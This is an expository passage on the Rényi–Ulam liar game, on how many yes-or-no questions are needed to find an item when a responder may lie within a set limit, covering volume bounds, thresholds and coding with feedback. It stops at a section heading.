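# Searching with adversarial lies: the Rényi–Ulam game and what it implies for debate judges

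## What is the Rényi–Ulam game?

The Rényi–Ulam game is a version of twenty questions in which some of the answers may be false. A questioner tries to identify an unknown item from a known list by asking yes-or-no questions. A responder answers them and may lie, but only within a limit that both players know in advance. Mathematicians study how many questions the questioner needs to be certain of the item, whatever the responder does, and how much lying makes certainty impossible. Many papers call the questioner Paul, after the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the responder Carole, an anagram of "oracle".

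### Twenty questions with one false answer

When every answer is true, Q yes-or-no questions can distinguish at most 2^Q items, because there are only 2^Q possible sequences of answers and each item needs its own. Twenty questions can therefore distinguish up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 items, which is enough to find any number from 0 to 999,999. The questioner can ask whether the number is below 500,000, then halve the remaining range with each further question. The questioner can also write the numbers in binary, with twenty digits each, and ask about the digits one at a time.

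Now suppose the responder can lie once. The number is 700,000, but the responder answers "yes" to the opening question. The questioner moves to the lower half and asks whether the number is below 250,000, then below 375,000, and so on. The truthful answer is "no" every time, so the search ends at 499,999 without any contradiction among the answers.

In *A Simple Solution to Ulam's Liar Game with One Lie*, Osthus and Watkinson (2007) count the candidates left after twenty questions in the binary-digit version, rounding the list up to 2^20 numbers. A candidate is an item that could still be the answer, given the responses so far and the lies the rules allow. Exactly one number agrees with all twenty answers. For each answer, there is another number that agrees with the other nineteen, and that number is the right one if that answer was the lie. So 21 candidates remain, where the truthful game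 would have left one. The questioner has to keep asking, and the responder may have saved the lie for those extra questions.

### Origins

The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published the first version of the game in 1961. Hungarians call twenty questions the Bar Kokhba game, after the leader of a Jewish revolt against Rome. Ahlswede, Cicalese and colleagues list this as Rényi's name for the problem in *Two Batch Search with Lie Cost*. Rényi supposed that a given percentage of the answers are wrong and calculated how many randomly chosen questions it takes to find the item. Hardly anyone noticed the paper for many years.

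Stanisław Ulam posed the problem independently in his 1976 autobiography, *Adventures of a Mathematician*. The blog post *Binary Search, the Ulam game and Coding Theory* reproduces the passage, in which he describes the ordinary game with a million numbers and then adds, "Now suppose one were allowed to lie once or twice". He asks how many questions one would then need and remarks that nobody had solved this in general. The book drew the computer scientists Rivest, Meyer and colleagues to the subject, as they acknowledge at the end of their paper, *Coping with Errors in Binary Search Procedures*.

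By then an engineer, Berlekamp (1964), had already worked on the same problem under another description. *Block coding with noiseless feedback*, Berlekamp's doctoral thesis at MIT under the information theorist Robert Gallager, studied how to send messages over an unreliable line when the sender can see what arrives. According to Ahlswede and colleagues, Berlekamp called the game the "Quiet-Question-Noisy-Answer Game". The questions get through undisturbed, but the answers may not.

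### Why the responder need not pick a number

In the story, the responder thinks of an item at the start. Osthus and Watkinson, like most authors, drop this requirement and let the responder make up the answers along the way, provided that at least one candidate always remains possible. The questioner needs the same number of questions either way.

To guarantee finding an item the responder chose in advance, a questioner needs a strategy that works for every item and every permitted pattern of lies. Such a strategy also works against a responder who improvises. If it left two candidates, a responder who had chosen either one at the start could have given the same answers within the same limit on lies, so the strategy would not have guaranteed finding the item. Conversely, a strategy that works against every improvising responder also works against one who commits to an item, because an improviser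 can give any answers that a committed responder can.

Both players can see the whole position, as in chess, and there are no draws, so for any given number of items, questions and lies, one of them must have a winning strategy. The position records, for each item, how many lies the responder must have told so far if that item is the answer. Gupta and Zhang, in *List Decoding Bounds for Binary Codes with Noiseless Feedback*, represent each item as a coin that starts at position 0 on a number line. In each round the questioner splits the coins into two groups, and the responder picks which group moves up one step. A coin is out once it has moved more steps than the permitted number of lies, and the questioner wins if at most one coin is left at the end.

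For example, suppose the candidates are the numbers 0 to 7 and the responder may lie once. The questioner asks whether each of the three binary digits is 1, and the responder answers "no" each time. The tally is now zero lies for 0 and one each for 1, 2 and 4. The other four numbers would need at least two lies, so they are ruled out. The questioner next asks, "Is it 0?" If the responder answers "yes", then 1, 2 and 4 move to two lies and the game ends after four questions. If the responder answers "no", all four remaining candidates have one lie each. The responder must now answer truthfully, so two more questions finish the search, for a total of six at worst.

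### How much lying the rules allow

A responder with no limit on errors could toss a coin for every answer, and the questioner would learn nothing. Aslam and Dhagat, in *Searching in the Presence of Linearly Bounded Errors*, distinguish three ways of limiting errors.

The simplest limit on lying is a lie budget, k, the largest number of false answers the responder may give in the whole game. Ulam's "once or twice" is a budget of one or two. Because the budget doesn't grow with the length of the game, the questioner can always find the answer by asking enough questions.

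Asking more questions helps less when the limit on lies is a share, r, the largest fraction of the answers that may be false. If r is one tenth, the responder may lie 5 times in 50 questions and 10 times in 100. Because the number of allowed lies grows with the number of questions, it is no longer obvious that any number of questions is enough. If the questioner can always win when r is small but not when r is large, the value of r that separates the two cases is called the threshold.

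In the remaining model, errors are random. Each answer is false with probability p, the random error rate, independently of the other answers and of the question. Even an unbroken run of false answers has some small probability, so the questioner can't reach certainty and has to settle for a chosen level of confidence. The rate p must be below one half, because at one half the answers carry no information. Aslam and Dhagat give an example of how a share of 10 per cent differs from a random error rate of 10 per cent. A long stretch of correct answers followed by a short burst of false ones is unlikely when the errors are random, but a malicious responder can produce it on purpose, so the questioner has to be ready for it.

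### Which questions, and when

*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 2004) sorts the possible questions by how much freedom they give the questioner. A bit question asks whether a particular binary digit of the number is 1. A comparison question asks whether the number is smaller than some y. A membership question asks whether the number is in a given set, which can be any set, so bit and comparison questions are special cases. For a million numbers there are 20 bit questions, 999,999 comparison questions worth asking, and 2^1,000,000 sets. If the questioner cannot win with membership questions, they cannot win with bit or comparison questions either.

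The order of play also matters. In the batch game, the responder reads the full list of questions before answering any. The questioner therefore cannot follow up on a suspicious answer, and the responder can see where a lie will do the most damage. In the adaptive game, the questioner asks one question at a time and can base each on the earlier answers, and the limit applies only to the total number of lies. The prefix-bounded game is also adaptive, but the share of lies among all answers so far must stay within the limit after every answer.

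With 100 questions and a lie share of one fifth, the responder in the adaptive game may answer the first twenty questions falsely and the remaining eighty truthfully. In the prefix-bounded game, lies can never exceed one fifth of the answers given so far, so the first four answers must be true and the first ten can contain at most two lies. The responder can still use later any lies not used early. These rules greatly affect the threshold, which with membership questions is 1/4 in the batch game, 1/3 in the adaptive game and 1/2 in the prefix-bounded game, a result that Dhagat and colleagues credit to Joel Spencer and Peter Winkler.

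### The same problem on a noisy channel

Coding theory studies how a sender can get a message to a receiver over a channel that may flip some of the bits. In the version with feedback, the sender learns after each bit what the receiver got. Gupta and Zhang treat this setting and the Rényi–Ulam game as equivalent. The message is the unknown item, the receiver is the questioner, the bits sent are true answers, and a flipped bit is a lie.

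The receiver on a channel sends no questions, but feedback takes the place of adaptivity. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a strategy that specifies the first question and the next question after every possible run of answers. Because the sender sees each bit as it arrived, including any flips, the sender always knows which question the receiver has reached and transmits the true answer to it. The responder's role in the game is split here between an honest sender, who knows the message, and an adversary, who flips bits. Rivest and colleagues trace this observation, for the case where the number of lies grows in proportion to the number of questions, to a 1971 paper by J. P. M. Schalkwijk and an unpublished paper by T. H. Brylawski, "The Mathematics of Watergate".

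Without feedback, the sender cannot follow the receiver's progress, so the two must fix all the questions in advance. Marini and Montagna (2005) describe this batch game as just the theory of error-correcting codes. Each item has a codeword, the list of true answers to all the questions. The questioner can withstand k lies exactly when every two codewords differ in at least 2k+1 places. If two codewords differed in only 2k places, the responder could match one in half of those places and the other in the rest. Either item would then fit the answers with k lies, so the questioner could not tell which was correct.

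Coding theory also measures efficiency by the rate, which is the number of bits identified per question, or log2 of the number of items, divided by the number of questions. Twenty truthful questions for 2^20 items have a rate of 1. In 1956 Claude Shannon showed that feedback does not raise a channel's capacity, the highest rate at which nearly error-free communication over it is possible. In an abstract reprinted by Celebratio Mathematica, an online collection of mathematicians' work, Berlekamp wrote that when he began, there was some doubt whether feedback served any purpose at all. He found that at low rates it makes errors much less probable. He also thought his strategies would suit the design of experiments, where a researcher can change the next experiment in light of the last one. The benefit is easier to see against an adversary, where feedback raises the limit on the fraction of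 lies from 1/4 in the batch game to 1/3 in the adaptive game. Gupta and Zhang credit Berlekamp with proving the 1/3 limit.

### Asking every question several times

The obvious defence against a lie budget of k is to ask every question 2k+1 times and accept the majority answer. At most k of the answers to any one question are false, so at least k+1 are true. For a million items and one lie, this means asking twenty questions three times each, or 60 questions, at a rate of about one third. With two lies, the total is 100. The method works even in the batch game, and on a channel it amounts to sending each bit several times.

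It also wastes questions, because the questioner protects all twenty against a lie when only one answer can be false. Dhagat and colleagues give an adaptive variant for bit questions that needs fewer, (k+1)M + k for numbers with M binary digits and up to k lies. With one lie, the questioner asks about each digit twice. If the two answers agree, they must be true, because only one lie is allowed. If they disagree, asking a third time gives the true answer. Twenty digits therefore take at most 41 questions. The questioner can also stop repeating questions once a disagreement has shown that the lie has been used. A responder who lies about the first digit then loses after 22 questions, while one who waits until the last digit lasts for 41, because the questioner has to keep repeating questions until the lie appears.

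Repetition works badly when the responder may lie in a share r of all answers. If the questioner asks about each of twenty digits t times, the game has 20t answers, and the responder may lie in 20rt of them. The responder can use all of those lies on a single digit. Ignoring rounding, the majority answer for that digit is sure to be correct only if 20rt is less than t/2, so r must be below one in forty. Asking more times does not help, because t cancels out. With thirty digits, the limit drops to one in sixty.

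The questioner can do far better than this with membership questions. Osthus and Watkinson report that Andrzej Pelc proved that the questioner needs exactly 25 questions for a million numbers and one lie, only five more than without lies.

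## How many questions are needed when at most k answers are lies?

A counting method that Berlekamp developed for noisy channels gives a lower bound on the number of questions needed for a list of any length and any limit k on lies. Pelc's 25 questions for a million numbers match this bound. When k is fixed and the list is long enough, the number needed is either the bound or one more.

### The weight of a position

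A candidate's lie count is the number of lies told so far if that candidate is the item. This is the position of the candidate's coin in the previous section. The state of the game is the list (x0, x1, …, xk), where xi is the number of candidates with lie count i. A game with n items starts in the state (n, 0, …, 0).

Suppose that j questions remain. The responder can answer them in 2^j different ways, and some of those sequences would leave a given candidate in the game. Whatever the questioner asks, one of the two answers agrees with the candidate and the other raises its lie count. A candidate with a lie count of i can afford k − i more disagreements, so it survives every sequence that has at most that many. The number of such sequences is

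C(j,0) + C(j,1) + … + C(j,k−i),

where C(j,t) is the number of ways to choose t questions out of j. This sum is the candidate's weight, a definition that Rivest and colleagues credit to Berlekamp. The weight of a state is the total over all its candidates. In a game with one lie, a candidate with a lie count of 0 weighs j + 1, because the responder can lie about it in any one of the j remaining answers or not at all. A candidate with a lie count of 1 weighs 1, because every remaining answer must agree with it.

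Before any question, the weights of the two states that could follow add up to the weight of the present state. To see why, take a candidate that can afford m more lies with j questions left, and write S(j,m) for its weight, C(j,0) + … + C(j,m). After one of the two answers it can still afford m lies, with j − 1 questions left. After the other it can afford only m − 1. Since C(j,t) = C(j−1,t) + C(j−1,t−1), it follows that

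S(j,m) = S(j−1,m) + S(j−1,m−1).

If m is 0, the last term is zero because the candidate is eliminated. So each candidate's two possible future weights add up to its present weight, and the same holds for the whole state.

We can check this on the game with eight numbers and one lie from the previous section. With six questions left, each number weighs 7, so the state weighs 56. The three questions about binary digits each halve the weight, to 28, then 14, then 7. With three questions left, one candidate has a lie count of 0 and weighs 4, and three have a count of 1 and weigh 1 each. The next question is "Is it 0?" A "yes" leads to a state of weight 3 and a "no" to a state of weight 4.

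This property gives the responder a simple strategy, which is to work out the weights of both possible states and choose the answer that leads to the heavier one. The weight then never falls by more than half. If it is above 2^q at the start of a game with q questions, it is above 2^(q−1) after the first answer, and still above 1 after the last. With no questions left every surviving candidate weighs exactly 1, so at least two candidates remain and the questioner has lost. A questioner can therefore win only if

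n × S(q,k) ≤ 2^q.

This is the volume bound. Each item takes up S(q,k) of the 2^q possible answer sequences, and no two items can share a sequence, because the questioner could not then tell them apart. With five questions, the eight numbers would need 48 sequences, but only 32 exist, so the six questions in the example were the fewest possible.

Joel Spencer found another way to interpret the weight, which Osthus and Watkinson recommend because it extends more easily to larger lie budgets. Suppose the responder tosses a fair coin for each answer. Each answer then agrees with a given candidate with probability one half, whatever the question, so the candidate's weight divided by 2^j is the probability that it survives to the end. The sum of these probabilities over all candidates is the average number of survivors. If that average is above 1 at the start, then whatever strategy the questioner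 uses, some sequence of tosses leaves at least two candidates. The questioner therefore has no winning strategy, and since one of the two players must have one, the responder does. The responder can get the same result without chance by always giving the answer that leaves the heavier state.

### A million numbers

With one lie, S(q,1) is q + 1. For a million numbers and 24 questions, the starting weight is 25 million, which exceeds 2^24 (about 16.8 million), so the responder wins. With 25 questions, the weight is 26 million, which is below 2^25 (about 33.6 million).

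Meeting the bound does not guarantee that the questioner can win. Pelc recalls in *Abstracts of papers published in 1987* that earlier results by Rivest and colleagues and by Spencer had narrowed the answer to 25 or 26 questions. Pelc's exact solution showed that it is 25.

Osthus and Watkinson give a short strategy for those 25 questions. The questioner first asks for each of the number's twenty binary digits. The answers leave one number with a lie count of 0 and twenty with a count of 1. With five questions left, the weight is 6 + 20 = 26, which is below the limit of 32. The questioner then asks about a set that contains the number with a count of 0 and eleven of the other twenty.

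If the answer is "no", those eleven drop out and ten candidates remain, all with a lie count of 1. The responder can't lie again, so four more answers can separate up to sixteen candidates. If the answer is "yes", the nine numbers outside the set drop out, and the weight is 5 + 11 = 16, exactly the limit for four questions. While the answers stay "yes", the questioner asks about the number with a count of 0 together with four of the eleven, then together with one of those four, and finally alone. A "no" at these steps leaves eight, four or two candidates respectively, with three, two or one questions left to separate them.

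The arithmetic is the same for larger k, but the sums are longer. The last column shows how many questions the adaptive repetition method from the previous section needs.

| Lie budget | Too few questions (weight > limit) | Bound met (weight ≤ limit) | Repeating digit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 (25 million > 16.8 million) | 25 (26 million ≤ 33.6 million) | 41 |
| 2 | 28 (407 million > 268 million) | 29 (436 million ≤ 537 million) | 62 |
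| 3 | 32 (5.49 billion > 4.29 billion) | 33 (6.02 billion ≤ 8.59 billion) | 83 |

The questioner can attain all three minimums. *Solution of Ulam's problem on binary search with two lies* (Czyzowicz, Mundici and Pelc, 1988) proved that 29 questions are enough for two lies, which answers the "twice" part of Ulam's "once or twice". *Solution of Ulam's Problem on Binary Search with Four Lies* (Auletta, Negro and Parlati) credits Negro and M. Sereno with proving that 33 are enough for three lies.

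With four lies, the volume bound gives different results for a list of 2^20 numbers and a list of a million. Auletta and colleagues give a 37-question strategy for 2^20 numbers, and the bound rules out 36 for a list of that size. They also call 37 optimal for a million numbers, but the bound does not establish that. With 36 questions, a million numbers weigh about 66.7 billion, which is under the limit of about 68.7 billion, so deciding between 36 and 37 takes a finer argument than counting weights. Hill, Karim and Berlekamp (1998) solved the problem for 2^20 numbers and any number of lies in *The solution of a problem of Ulam on searching with lies*. According to Osthus and Watkinson, the values for exactly a million are also known for any number of lies.

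### When meeting the bound is not enough

With five items, five questions and one lie, the responder wins even though the starting weight, 5 × 6 = 30, is under the limit of 32. The first question can at best split the items two against three. If the questioner asks about the two and the responder answers "no", the other three keep a lie count of 0 and weigh 5 each, while the two now weigh 1 each. The total is 17, which is over the limit of 16 for four questions. Splitting the items one against four is worse, since the responder can then reach a weight of 21. An even split would leave a weight of 15 after either answer, but five items can't be divided evenly, so the questioner needs six questions.

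Pelc's theorem for one lie says that an uneven first split is the only thing that can go wrong. If n is even, the first question can halve the list, and q questions are enough exactly when n(q+1) ≤ 2^q. If n is odd, the responder sides with the larger part of the list, which has (n+1)/2 items. Those items now weigh q each and the remaining (n−1)/2 weigh 1 each. Their total must not exceed 2^(q−1), and doubling both sides gives Pelc's condition for odd n:

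n(q+1) + (q−1) ≤ 2^q.

For five items and five questions, the left side is 34. A million is an even number of items, so the plain volume bound applies.

Osthus and Watkinson give a simpler strategy that sometimes takes more questions than the best one. They round the list up to a power of two so that the questioner can start by asking about binary digits. The shortest list for which this takes an extra question has 17 items, where their strategy takes nine questions and the best takes eight. They show that their strategy never takes more than two extra questions.

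Auletta and colleagues report that W. Guzicki solved the two-lie problem for lists of every size, and that some exceptional sizes need one more question than the bound. For three lies, Negro and Sereno found similar exceptions among short lists whose size is a power of two.

Spencer showed in 1992 that such exceptions make little difference when k is fixed. Doerr, Lengler and Steurer report in *The Interval Liar Game* that the questioner wins with q questions for lists of up to 2^q / S(q,k) items, apart from a factor that approaches 1 as q grows. Spencer's argument gives a sharper result, that the longest list the questioner can handle falls short of 2^q / S(q,k) by at most a constant number of items, which depends on k but not on q. Since one more question nearly doubles this length, the volume bound is at most one question too low once the list is long enough.

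The strategy behind the theorem is to choose each set so that the "yes" state and the "no" state weigh the same. The questioner splits each group of candidates as evenly as possible and then corrects the remaining imbalance with candidates whose lie count is already k. These weigh only 1 each, so they allow fine adjustments.

In the two-lie game with a million numbers, for example, the questioner first asks for the twenty binary digits. One number then has a lie count of 0, twenty have a count of 1 and 190 have a count of 2. Nine questions remain, and the weight is 46 + 200 + 190 = 436. The questioner puts the number with a count of 0 in the next set, along with ten of the twenty. The ten inside balance the ten outside, but the single number will weigh 37 after a "yes" and 9 after a "no", a difference of 28. To offset this, the questioner puts 81 of the 190 in the set and leaves 109 out.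 Either answer then leaves a state of weight 218, well under the limit of 256 for eight questions.

At the start of the game every lie count is 0, so the questioner has no low-weight candidates with which to balance the two answers. That is why the questioner with five items was in trouble after one question. Spencer proved that this shortage matters only at the beginning. If q is large enough for the given k, a questioner who can keep the weight within the limit for the first k questions can win the whole game, because by then enough candidates have a lie count of k. Near the end, at most one candidate has a lie count below k. The questioner can then finish much as in the last five questions of the one-lie game, by pairing that candidate with the right number of others. Pelc's condition for odd lists fits this pattern, since with one lie only the first question can cause trouble.

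### What each extra lie costs

Taking logarithms of the volume bound (to base 2, as in the rest of this section unless stated otherwise) separates the cost of the search from the cost of the lies:

q ≥ log n + log S(q,k).

The term log n is the number of questions needed when every answer is true. S(q,k) is the number of ways to place up to k lies among q answers. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) explains the bound in terms of information. A questioner who has identified the item can tell which answers were false. The answers must therefore determine both the item and the positions of the lies, and each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. The positions take about k log q bits, which is roughly k log log n because q is not much larger than log n when there are few lies.

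Identifying one of a million numbers takes 19.9 bits, which rounds up to 20 questions. With one lie and 25 questions, there are 26 possibilities for the lie, including no lie, and these add 4.7 bits. The total of 24.6 rounds up to 25. With two lies the total is 28.7 bits, which rounds up to 29, and with three it is 32.5, which rounds up to 33. The first lie therefore adds five questions, and the next two add four each. The later lies add slightly fewer because the order of the lies doesn't matter, only the set of positions.

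The number of extra questions needed to allow for one lie grows very slowly with n, the length of the list. Squaring n doubles log n but adds only 1 to log log n. For a million numbers, allowing one lie adds five questions. For a trillion, it adds six, raising the total from 40 to 46.

The questioner can come close to this minimum even with comparison questions. Rivest and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed is log n + k log log n + O(k log k), where the last term is at most a constant times k log k. They also found that the same formula holds if the responder can lie only when saying "no".

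Their method represents the list as a line of length 1, divided into n equal stretches, one for each number, and measures weight by length instead of number of candidates. As the cut-off y in the question "Is it below y?" moves from left to right, the weight of the "yes" state rises continuously from less than half of the total to more than half, so some cut-off must balance the two states exactly. This is often impossible with whole items. After q questions, the part of the line that could still contain the answer has a total length of S(q,k)/2^q, the smallest that any kind of yes-or-no question can guarantee.

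This remaining part may be in several pieces, and the questioner then needs up to k more comparisons to find the right one. The method therefore takes at most k more questions than the volume bound. For a million numbers, that means at most 26 questions with one lie, 31 with two and 36 with three. Asking about sets more general than a single range can close the gap. According to *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game* (2017), sets of at most four intervals suffice for three lies.

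Dagan and colleagues also use comparisons, but their strategy detects lies during the search. When the number was 700,000 and the responder falsely placed it in the lower half, every later truthful answer was "no". If the questioner suitably randomizes the starting point, the answers in an honest search look much like coin tosses, so r identical answers in a row have a probability of only about 2^−r. The questioner therefore suspects the answer to question d if roughly the next log d answers all point the other way, and then asks that question again and discards what came after it. A shorter wait would cause too many false alarms, and a longer one would waste more questions on each lie. Since a search has about log n steps, each lie wastes about log log n questions before the questioner catches it.

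If the lies must come close together, the questioner no longer needs that many extra questions for each one. Doerr and colleagues study a game in which all the lies fall within k consecutive questions, as they might when a storm disturbs a radio link. The questioner needs only about log n + log log n + k questions, because there is only one stretch of bad answers to find. For a million numbers and k = 3, their theorem guarantees success with 28 questions, compared with the 33 required when three lies can fall anywhere.

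### When some items are likelier than others

The formulas so far concern the worst case over a list in which any item may turn out to be the answer. Dagan and colleagues consider an item drawn at random from a probability distribution μ that both players know, and ask how many questions the questioner needs on average against a responder who knows the item and may lie up to k times. Without lies, the answer is within one question of the entropy H(μ), the average of log(1/μ(x)), where μ(x) is the probability of item x. With lies, it is approximately

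H(μ) + k × H₂(μ),

where H₂(μ) is the average of log log(1/μ(x)). The error is at most of order k log k plus k times the average of log log log(1/μ(x)). If all n items are equally likely, the formula becomes log n + k log log n again.

Suppose there are 8 common items, each with probability 1/16, and 32,768 rare ones, each with probability 1/65,536, so that the chosen item is common half of the time. A common item contributes 4 to the first average and 2 to the second, and a rare item contributes 16 and 4. The main terms are therefore 10 questions plus 3 for each lie. If all 32,776 items were equally likely, the main terms would be 15 questions plus about 3.9 for each lie. The error terms matter in a game this small, so these figures illustrate the formula but are only approximate counts.

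As before, the questioner reaches a likely item sooner, so the responder has fewer answers in which to lie. A questioner who misestimates the probabilities needs more questions on average. The main part of the increase is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far an estimated distribution is from the true one.

Samanta, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle*, score forecasts by roughly the number of questions needed to find the outcome in a game with k lies. In each round, a forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. If the actual outcome had probability p, the forecaster's loss is log(1/p) + k log log(1/p + c), where c is a constant of at least 1. The paper gives a method whose total loss exceeds that of the best fixed forecast, chosen with hindsight, by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of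 rounds. The upper bound on this excess is proportional to k.

### Larger lie budgets

The remainder in the formula of Rivest and colleagues matters little for two or three lies, but for a large budget the term k log k can exceed everything else. *Sorting and Searching With a Faulty Comparison Oracle* (Long, 1992) shows that the method of Rivest and colleagues does much better than the formula suggests, never taking more than 8 ln n + 5k + 1 comparisons, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a million numbers and 100 lies, that is 611 questions, compared with 2,120 for the adaptive repetition method. Any strategy needs more than k plus the whole part of log n, so the method is within a constant factor of the best possible.

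Long's limit also applies when the number of lies allowed grows with the length of the game. If the responder may lie in a share r of q answers, then k is rq, and the questioner is sure to win once q is at least 8 ln n + 5rq + 1. Some q meets this condition whenever r is below one fifth, however long the list is. This is already far better than repeating digit questions, which tolerates a smaller share of lies as the list grows.

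## What share of the answers can be lies before the search fails?

Long's method wins whenever fewer than one fifth of the answers are false, but a questioner who may ask about any set can win against a larger share of lies. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, found the exact limit for each of the three ways of playing. In the table, n is the number of items and r is the share of answers that may be lies. In a game of q questions, the responder may tell at most k lies, where k is rq rounded down. Logarithms are to base 2.

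| Game | Threshold | Below it | Exactly at it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 1/4 | Questioner wins in a number of questions proportional to log n | Questioner wins, but the number of questions is proportional to n | Responder wins once n passes a limit that depends on r |
| Adaptive | 1/3 | Questioner wins in a number of questions proportional to log n | Responder wins if n is 5 or more | Responder wins if n is 5 or more |
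| Prefix-bounded | 1/2 | Questioner wins in a number of questions proportional to log n | Responder wins if n is 3 or more | Responder wins if n is 3 or more |

Below the threshold, lies multiply the number of questions needed by a factor that depends on r, the share of lies, but not on the length of the list. Above it, no number of questions is enough. The only intermediate case is in the batch game, when the share of lies is exactly 1/4. Dhagat and colleagues mention that Lajos Pósa also found some of these results but did not publish them.

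### Why one third is too many

Three candidates are enough to defeat the questioner in the adaptive game. Gupta, Guruswami and Zhang (2022) give a version of the argument in *Binary Error-Correcting Codes with Minimal Noiseless Feedback* and trace it to Berlekamp. Any yes-or-no question has the same correct answer for at least two of the three candidates, and the responder gives that answer. Each answer would therefore be a lie for at most one candidate.

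The responder continues until one candidate, say A, reaches a lie count of k + 1 and is eliminated. If B and C have lie counts of b and c by then, the responder has given at least k + 1 + b + c answers. After that, a question matters only if it separates B from C, and the responder can choose which of the two to contradict. B can be contradicted k − b more times without being eliminated, and C k − c more times, so both last for at least another 2k − b − c questions. Adding the two stages gives at least 3k + 1 questions, because b and c cancel. So if q is at most 3k + 1, at least two candidates remain whatever the questioner asks.

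With two lies allowed, for example, the responder can keep the answer among three candidates, A, B and C, uncertain for seven questions. Suppose the questioner asks "Is it A?" three times. The responder says "no" each time, which rules out A and is consistent with both B and C. The questioner then asks "Is it B?" four times, and the responder says "yes" twice and "no" twice. Either B or C could still be the answer, because the responder would have lied exactly twice in each case.

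If r is at least one third, k is at least q/3 rounded down, so q is at most 3k + 2. With three candidates, the responder can last only 3k + 1 questions, but with five items the responder can last one more. The first question leaves at least three of the five on one side, and the responder gives the answer consistent with that side. Those three items still have no lies counted against them, and at most 3k + 1 questions remain. The game with five items, five questions and one lie, which the responder won in the previous section, is the case k = 1.

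With only three or four items, the questioner can win by asking just two questions. A third of two rounds down to zero, so both answers must be true, and two true answers can distinguish four items. The same strategy works for any lie share below one half, which is why the table gives five items as the shortest list on which the responder always wins.

### Searching by halves when the share is smaller

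Dhagat and colleagues give a strategy that lets the questioner win whenever the share of lies is below one third. It is similar to ordinary binary search, except that the questioner can back up after finding a contradiction.

The questioner rounds the list up to 2^M numbers, so that M is log n or slightly more. The questioner then keeps a chain of intervals, each a half of the one before it, and has a "yes" answer placing the number in each interval. To extend the chain, the questioner asks whether the number is in the left half of the latest interval, and adds that half if the answer is "yes". If the answer is "no", the questioner asks about the right half, and adds it if that answer is "yes".

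If the answer is "no" for both halves, something is wrong. The responder has said that the number is in the interval, that it is not in the left half and that it is not in the right half. At least one of these three answers must be a lie, but the questioner cannot tell which, so all three go. The chain loses its latest interval and the search resumes from the one before. (If both "no" answers concern the halves of the full list, the questioner discards just those two.)

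Once the chain reaches a single number, the questioner keeps asking about that number. Each "yes" adds another copy of the number to the chain. A "no" contradicts the latest "yes", and the questioner discards both.

Suppose the questioner moves into a right half after hearing "no" about the left half, and later has to back out. That "no" is still usable, so the questioner should keep it and ask only about the right half again. A questioner who forgot it would need two questions to re-enter the right half and two more to reach the next contradiction, so the responder could stop all progress by lying in only one of every four answers.

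In the following game, the questioner searches for a number from 0 to 7, and up to one sixth of the answers may be lies. The formula derived below gives 14 questions, so the responder may lie twice. The number is 5.

| Question | Answer | What the questioner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it in 0–3? | No | Asks about the other half |
| 2. Is it in 4–7? | Yes | Adds 4–7 to the chain |
| 3. Is it in 4–5? | No (lie) | Asks about the other half |
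| 4. Is it in 6–7? | No | Discards answers 2, 3 and 4, but keeps answer 1 |
| 5. Is it in 4–7? | Yes | Adds 4–7 again |
| 6. Is it in 4–5? | Yes | Adds 4–5 |
| 7. Is it 4? | Yes (lie) | Adds 4 |
| 8. Is it 4? | No | Discards answers 7 and 8 |
| 9. Is it 4? | No | Asks about the other half |
| 10. Is it 5? | Yes | Adds 5 |
| 11–14. Is it 5? | Yes each time | Adds 5 four more times |

To find how many questions the strategy needs, let d be the number of groups the questioner discards by the end. Each group has at most three answers. At least one of them is a lie, so d is at most rq. The search could fail in two ways.

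The search could end before the chain reaches a single number. In that case, the chain has at most M − 1 intervals. Each interval accounts for at most two questions, a "yes" for the interval itself and perhaps a "no" for the other half. An unfinished step may add one more "no". The total number of questions is therefore at most 2(M − 1) + 1 + 3d, which is no more than 2M − 1 + 3rq.

The chain could also end at a wrong number that the responder has confirmed u times. Those u confirmations are all lies, and each of the d discarded groups contains at least one more, so u + d is at most rq. Reaching the number and getting the first confirmation took at most 2M questions outside the discarded groups, and the other u − 1 confirmations took one each. So q is at most 2M + (u − 1) + 3d, which equals 2M − 1 − 2u + 3(u + d). Since u is at least 1, this is at most 2M − 3 + 3rq.

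Both kinds of failure therefore require q(1 − 3r) to be at most 2M − 1. The number of questions that Dhagat and colleagues prescribe is large enough to exclude them:

q = (2M + 1)/(1 − 3r), rounded up.

The factor 1 − 3r arises because each lie can waste three questions. If a share r of the q answers are lies, they waste up to 3rq questions, and only the rest extend the chain. For a million numbers (M = 20), the formula gives 59 questions when r is 10 per cent, 103 at 20 per cent, 410 at 30 per cent and 4,100 at 33 per cent.

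### Other strategies that reach one third

Gupta and colleagues describe another way of backing up after mistakes, which researchers use widely in coding for two-way communication. The questioner builds up the number's binary digits one at a time, asking three questions in each round:

- Are the digits so far correct, and is the next digit 0?
- Are the digits so far correct, and is the next digit 1?
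- Is there a mistake in the digits so far?

In each round, exactly one of the true answers is "yes", and it determines whether the questioner adds a 0, adds a 1 or deletes the latest digit. If the responder lies once in a round, the questioner hears either no "yes" or two, detects the error and does nothing. A wrong step requires two lies in the same round, and one round without lies undoes it. After the last real digit, the questioner keeps adding dummy digits so that later mistakes damage those before the real ones.

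Here too, each lie adds three questions. A single lie wastes one round, and two lies in a round waste that round and the one that repairs it. The questioner needs the good rounds to outnumber the wrong steps by M, which takes about 3M/(1 − 3r) questions, 50% more than interval halving needs.

In Spencer and Winkler's strategy, which does not involve backing up, the questioner ranks the candidates by lie count before each question, from lowest to highest, and asks whether the item is one of those with an odd rank. Gupta and colleagues explain that the sum of the three lowest lie counts then rises by about one per question on average, whatever the responder answers. When only two candidates remain, they have ranks 1 and 2, so every answer contradicts exactly one of them.

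The proof that this is enough uses the sum of the three lowest lie counts, with the third-lowest capped at q/3, where q is the number of questions. After q questions this sum is about q, so the two lowest counts must add up to at least about 2q/3, and the higher of them must be at least about q/3. A responder whose share of lies is clearly below one third cannot have told that many, which rules out that candidate and leaves at most one. In the impossibility proof, the responder keeps the same sum from rising by more than one per answer, so both arguments give a threshold of one third.

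### Settling for a shortlist

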